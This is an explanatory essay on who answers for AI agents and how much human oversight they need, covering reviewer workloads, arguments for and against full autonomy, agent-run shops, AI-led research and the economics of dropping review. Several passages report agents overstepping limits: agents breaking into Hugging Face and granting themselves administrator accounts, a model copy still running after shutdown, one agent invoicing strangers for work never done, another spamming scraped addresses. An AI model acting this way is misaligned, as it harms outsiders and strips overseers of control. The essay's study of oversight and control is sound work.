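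If every company had to name a person responsible for overseeing each of its agents, victims would know whom to contact, but that person might take the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its makers by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

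The events company could ask an employee to approve 2,000 agent actions in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the company could predict that she would miss many dangerous actions. If it can discipline her for missing one, it has less reason to slow the agents down or limit their access. The problem is worse when the harm starts at another firm, because she can't see that firm's agents.

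In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the case shows how hard it can be to assign blame fairly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do a very dull job, and it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself.

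Defenders of named overseers can reply that a person should answer only for what she had the power to see and stop. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company set a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when the work exceeds it, slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A company that ignored its own limit would find it hard to blame the reviewer. It could still set the limit too high, say at 2,000 actions a day, so an outsider should test the limit by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Ben Green, a public policy scholar, has similarly proposed that government agencies should have to show that human oversight of algorithms works before they rely on it.

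Another reply is that the overseer doesn't have to pay the damages. Employers are already liable for many of their employees' mistakes at work, so the company would usually pay even if the overseer was careless. She could still face dismissal, prosecution or public anger. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the owner of a system, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards. That would make it easier to hold the manager who set the workload responsible, as well as the person who clicked "approve".

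A company can also be blamed for something it couldn't prevent, such as a failure that reaches its agents through a public tool. But it chose to let its agents use that tool, and it can buy insurance or withdraw the agents. An employee who reviews the agents' actions usually can't do either.

The Matplotlib case is the best argument for naming an accountable owner. The operator could have shut the agent down at any time, but for days Shambaugh didn't know whom to ask. An accountable owner would have had real power over the agent and could fairly have been blamed for leaving it running.

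The objection is therefore much stronger against naming people who have no power to intervene than against naming an owner who does. When two firms' agents interact, no employee of either firm can see and stop both. If the agents trade in a marketplace, its operator is usually best placed to watch the whole exchange, and should have a duty to do so and a clear right to suspend agents. On the open web, a named person should above all be responsible for deciding whether to send the agent there at all.

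## Whether full autonomy is desirable or realistic

An owner whose name is on record can still send an agent onto the open web and never check on it again. Full autonomy raises four separate questions: whether agents can work alone, whether firms will let them, whether the law allows it, and whether it is a good idea. People who argue about full autonomy often answer one of these as if it settled the others.

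The answers can differ for the same agent. The manager's agent can probably book a routine lunch by itself. The law mostly permits this, since the EU's oversight duties don't apply yet and won't cover catering when they do. Her company might still refuse because it doesn't want to explain a bad contract to a client. Or it might agree because a rival already has, which wouldn't make the decision wise.

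### Unwatched, unstoppable or self-directed

An unsupervised agent may still be easy to stop. If a manager's agent books lunches over the weekend on a $500 card, she can cancel the card from her phone on Saturday night.

An agent that nobody can stop is much more worrying than one that can be stopped, even if people can see exactly what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI believed it had shut down every copy of a family of models, then found another one running. OpenAI could stop that copy because it controlled the machine, but if the copy had been on someone else's machine, finding it would not have been enough to stop it.

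Whether an agent sets its own goals is a matter of degree. If the manager asks for lunch and the agent decides to get three quotes first, it has set a minor goal of its own. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models go further and invent their own businesses, one of which sells same-day funeral programmes. But Andon Labs supplied the aim of making a profit, so an agent that abandoned that aim to campaign for better funerals would have set its own goal in a stronger sense.

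An agent that nobody is expected to supervise can count as fully autonomous even if someone keeps a working stop button. Much of the disagreement about full autonomy is over whether someone keeps one.

### The argument against building such agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument against full autonomy. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much the model decides. The lunch examples are not from the paper.

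| Level | What the model decides | Lunch example | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a menu | Human |
| Router | Which of the program's paths to take | Sends an email to "bookings" or "complaints" | Mostly human; the system decides when functions run |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Fills in and sends a request for a quote | Human decides what functions do; the system decides how to run them |
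| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with what | Contacts caterers until it has a booking | Human decides what functions exist; the system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own booking software and uses it | System |

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
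2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond set limits can override human control altogether.
3. The harms that could follow include deaths, as well as breaches of privacy and security.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.
5. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The table and the argument don't quite match. The table puts Claude Code at the top level because it writes and runs code, even if a developer approves every command. An agent that uses only fixed tools sits one level lower, even if it pays deposits all weekend unsupervised. The paper's definition reduces the mismatch, because the words "beyond predefined constraints" exclude a coding agent that stays inside a sealed environment. The argument is therefore strongest as a case against agents that people may be unable to stop.

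Read that way, premise 2 has held up well. In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues could only say that an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. A year later, OpenAI's agents took control of a shared service and created administrator accounts for themselves.

Premise 4 has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values. They conclude that more autonomy increases risk for nine of these, including safety, privacy and accuracy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they find it can bring both benefits and risks. Their list of possible harms is useful, but they didn't measure how often those harms occur.

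It also leaves open how much the highest level of autonomy would add over the level below it. The researchers argue that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits, which is plausible if such agents can deliver most of the efficiency. A list of autonomy's general benefits can't show whether they can. That would require comparing the top two levels on the same work.

### Does giving up control always add risk?

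Premise 1 is false if it means that every transfer of control makes harm more likely. Suppose the caterer sends a corrected allergen sheet at 11:50 showing that the noodles contain nuts, and the manager is in a meeting until 12:30. An agent that has to ask her before changing the menu will let the noodles go out at noon, while one with permission to withdraw a dish can prevent the harm. Its worst mistake would leave some guests with less lunch.

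One benefit that Mitchell and colleagues imagine is an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases. The agent would be useless, or dangerous, if a remote supervisor had to approve each instruction. Similarly, automatic emergency braking works only because it doesn't wait for the driver.

Human control can also add errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, of which ten are bad and would cost the company $500 each. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch 13.6% of the bad ones and save $680. If she also wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 good bookings, and each rejection costs $20 in delay and rebooking, those rejections cost the company $990. Her review would therefore leave the company $310 worse off, before counting her pay.

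Giving up human control may reduce the average harm but make the worst possible harm greater. Automatic braking prevents many crashes, but a software fault could make a million cars brake at the same moment, which a million separate drivers would never do. People who judge such a system by its average harm can therefore disagree with people who judge it by its worst case without either group being wrong.

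Mitchell and colleagues give a 1980 false alarm as a worst case. Computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. Software could have made that comparison too, so the example doesn't prove that only a person can catch such an error. But it is a good reason to keep a person between the alarm and a missile launch, because delaying a response unnecessarily would have been far less bad than starting a war over a false alarm.

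### The case for full autonomy

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes an "autonomy-first" mindset, in which developers assume that less human involvement is always better and that complete independence is the goal. It argues that this is premature. But nobody has to value independence for its own sake to make a good case for full autonomy:

1. Supervision takes people's time, and waiting for a person can itself do harm.
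2. In some tasks, human reviewers catch so few errors that they prevent little harm.
3. Software can check agents more cheaply, and better alignment will leave fewer errors to catch.
4. Therefore, in a growing share of work, human supervision costs more than it is worth.

Waiting for human approval can cause deaths. Suppose a hospital network's agent notices 200,000 dangerous drug combinations a year and must wait for a doctor's approval before it holds a dose. If the wait kills one patient in every 10,000 cases, 20 patients die each year. If, without the approval step, mistaken holds that doctors would have stopped kill five patients a year, removing the step saves 15 lives a year on balance. These numbers are invented, but anyone who defends the approval step has to claim that it prevents more deaths than it causes.

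People can also lack the time to review every decision an agent makes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published, the company analysed more than a billion decisions by agents on its own systems in August 2026. At five seconds each, reading them would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for some 8,700 people. Instead, software checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flagged roughly 100,000 conversations a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

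Anthropic already runs agents whose actions people almost never see. It couldn't plausibly return to having people review every action, and the results for Claude Code's auto mode suggest that this would gain it little.

Mitchell and colleagues report that some proponents go further, arguing that complete agents would help people understand human intelligence, that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would have to be fully autonomous. If such a system could help end hunger, banning it would mean giving up an enormous benefit. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should still keep some control over it. That seems right, since a system could presumably work on hunger with a stop button, but requiring a person to approve each step might delay the benefits by years.

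### What the case leaves standing

Human supervision probably isn't worth the effort in a growing share of work. But that doesn't justify full autonomy, because some forms of supervision take much less effort than others. People can't approve a billion actions, but they can keep the power to stop the agents that take them with much less effort.

Suppose a reliable system for stopping all its agents costs the events company $2,000 a month and would prevent $5 million of damage if something went badly wrong. The system is worth having if the chance of needing it in any month is above one in 2,500, and few companies could show that their risk is lower than that. Similarly, the hospital's agent could hold the dose at once and tell a doctor, who could reverse the decision a few minutes later.

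Alignment is the hardest part of the case to assess. In their later paper on tired reviewers, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a perfect agent is neither realistic nor desirable, partly because failures are chances to learn. That reason is weak when the failure is a fatal dose. A better argument for oversight is that a perfect agent would be hard to recognise, since a badly aligned agent that behaves well during a trial could have the same clean record. A principal would need other evidence, such as a dependable way to inspect the agent's aims, before concluding that the stop button was unnecessary.

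One objection to the stop button is that the person holding it may behave worse than the agent. A manager could stop an agent to keep it from exposing her expenses fraud. The company can reduce this risk by logging every stop and requiring a second person to approve a permanent one, although that makes stopping slower.

### Agents in charge of real shops

Two phases of Anthropic's vending machine business provide evidence on whether agents can work alone. The first lost money in 2025. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second, in which newer Claude models ran the business under the name Claudius, with customer-tracking software, a record of what each item had cost and a web browser. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

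Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. When someone requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. This made the prices higher and the waits longer, but also more realistic.

An AI chief executive named Seymour Cash helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment. Staff sometimes found that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

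People still caught mistakes that both agents missed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Employees were trying to trick the agents, so ordinary customers would cause fewer such problems. But some of the improvement came because employees had grown tired of asking for discounts.

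Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before every purchase, and people stocked the shelves. The experiment therefore did not test full autonomy. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

Its partner Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna recommended the dismissal, while people reviewed it and carried it out. A person therefore had the last word on the decision that mattered most to someone else, although the headlines make Luna sound fully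 autonomous. The shop was losing money fast in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Businesses with no human help

Two later experiments removed the human help. In one, the Million-Bench test, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and email, and could create further agents. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

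Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so this loss is weak evidence that agents can't run one. But it illustrates that simulations can be a poor guide to real results. An earlier Astra model turned $500 into more than $15,000 in Andon Labs' simulated year of vending, where finding customers is much easier than for a new website.

The other experiment, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), is more troubling. It gave each of seven agents $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, most of it for running the models. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public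 forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle for more than half the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

Someone at Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The instruction made trouble more likely by mentioning only money, whereas Andon Labs had banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. But the experiment put the strangers who received the invoices at risk without their agreement, while the principal could lose only the money it had put in.

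### Research that AI leads

Agents have come much further in AI research than in shopkeeping. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Claude collaborated closely or had a larger role in at least 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

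Anthropic produced these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from records of its work in July, including chat messages, and sorting them into categories. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The estimate therefore depends on Claude models judging Claude's contribution, and rating errors could easily change the 26% figure by a lot. It is much harder to attribute the rise from under 1% in six months to such errors, unless the raters changed too.

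The people who build AI still seem to choose what it works on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In these sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. The sessions are already old by the field's standards.

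The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the remaining gap to close soon. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

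Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their methods now point to dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings, so the forecast and the 26% aren't fully independent evidence.

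Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Many are sceptical, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

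Even if the forecast is right, human supervision may still be useful in 2027. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In practice, a company can use the AI researchers and also employ people to supervise them. The forecasters are among those who expect agents to be able to work alone soonest, yet they want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to align such systems.

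### What firms allow

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms mostly used agents in two ways. Inside the firm, agents wrote code, did research or organised schedules, and people or software could check the output. Agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs and strict limits. One might extract information from submitted documents, or answer customers from an approved handbook and refuse when it found no relevant source.

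Firms accepted less flexible agents in return for more control, because an agent that embarrasses them in public damages their reputation, and some also had regulators to satisfy. Reid and colleagues couldn't yet identify a clear use for flexible, highly autonomous agents that face outsiders. They thought startups might find one first, but most of the startups they knew of were selling tightly limited agents too.

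This was a snapshot based on consultations with a selection of firms, and agents have improved since. It also leaves out much of the risk, because consumers can install a highly autonomous agent such as OpenClaw without a compliance department's approval. Large firms' caution therefore does little to protect a small business, such as a caterer, from a customer's agent.

### Why a firm might drop review anyway

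Firms may not stay cautious if their rivals stop. Suppose the events company and one competitor each earn $100,000 a month while people review their agents' contracts. A firm that drops review gains and loses in three ways:

- It saves *s* = $20,000 a month in reviewers' time.
- It can quote faster and charge less, which takes *b* = $30,000 of profit from a rival that still reviews.
- It loses *h* = $30,000 from errors that reviewers would have caught.

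If both drop review, neither takes business from the other. The table gives monthly profits, with the events company's first.

| | Rival reviews | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Events company reviews | $100,000, $100,000 | $70,000, $120,000 |
| Events company drops review | $120,000, $70,000 | $90,000, $90,000 |

The events company does better by dropping review whether its rival keeps it ($120,000 a month against $100,000) or drops it ($90,000 against $70,000). The rival faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies drop review, and each ends up $10,000 a month worse off than if both had kept it.

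More generally, dropping review pays for each firm when *s* + *b* > *h*, and hurts both when *h* > *s*. The dilemma therefore exists only when

*s* < *h* < *s* + *b*.

If *h* is below *s*, the reviewers cost more than they save, and both firms are right to drop them. This case may be common, given how few errors reviewers catch in some tasks. If *h* is above *s* + *b*, a firm will keep its reviewers whatever its rival does. So competitive pressure isn't always a reason to require human review. A law that forced firms to keep reviewers who cost more than they save would make both firms poorer.

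The table also leaves out harm to anyone other than the firms. Suppose each firm that drops review causes another $40,000 a month of harm to guests and suppliers. If the firms had to pay for all of it, *h* would rise to $70,000, above the $50,000 they could gain, and both would keep their reviewers. Having to pay for more than half of it would be enough.

### Changing the payoffs

A rule that requires human review works if the expected fine is more than the $20,000 a month that a firm gains by breaking it. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a firm in any month, the fine has to exceed $200,000. Inspectors should also test whether reviewers catch planted errors. Otherwise, firms will save money by hiring people who approve everything without checking it.

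Insurance that covers only the firm's own losses would not give it a reason to keep human review. If an insurer set each firm's premium at the average cost of its errors, using unreviewed agents would add $30,000 to the premium. The firm would pay that instead of $30,000 in losses, so it would still drop review. A flat premium would be worse, because the firm could drop review without paying for the extra errors at all. If the insurance also covered harm to outsiders, the extra premium would be $70,000, and the firm would keep review. But an insurer will charge for that harm only if the law makes the firm liable for it.

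Customers who care about review could change the game's payoffs without punishing firms that drop it. They would only have to be less tempted by a faster, cheaper quote, so that *b* falls below $10,000. But a reviewed lunch and an unreviewed one usually look the same, so a client who wants supervised agents would need a certificate from somebody who has checked.

The two firms might also keep reviewing without any outside help, because they meet every month. Suppose each will review for as long as the other does, and will stop for good if the other stops. Let *δ* again be the value of a dollar next month compared with a dollar now. Continuing to review pays when

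100 > 120(1 − *δ*) + 90*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* > 2/3.

Almost any firm values next month's money that highly. Collusion between sellers' agents keeps prices high for the same reason, except that here customers benefit too. Both arrangements fail if the firms can't see what each other is doing. A rival can easily find out what the events company charges, but not whether anyone reads its contracts. With 50 competitors instead of one, it would be even harder to notice that a firm had stopped reviewing contracts.

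AI developers face a version of this game with much higher stakes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable slowdown or pause in frontier AI development. Anthropic also says that its automation figures would probably shift if developers coordinated on pace. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so that they can check its safety practices and monitor such measures. If its rivals did the same, each developer could see whether the others were still supervising their agents, and would have less reason to stop supervising its own out of fear that the others had already stopped.
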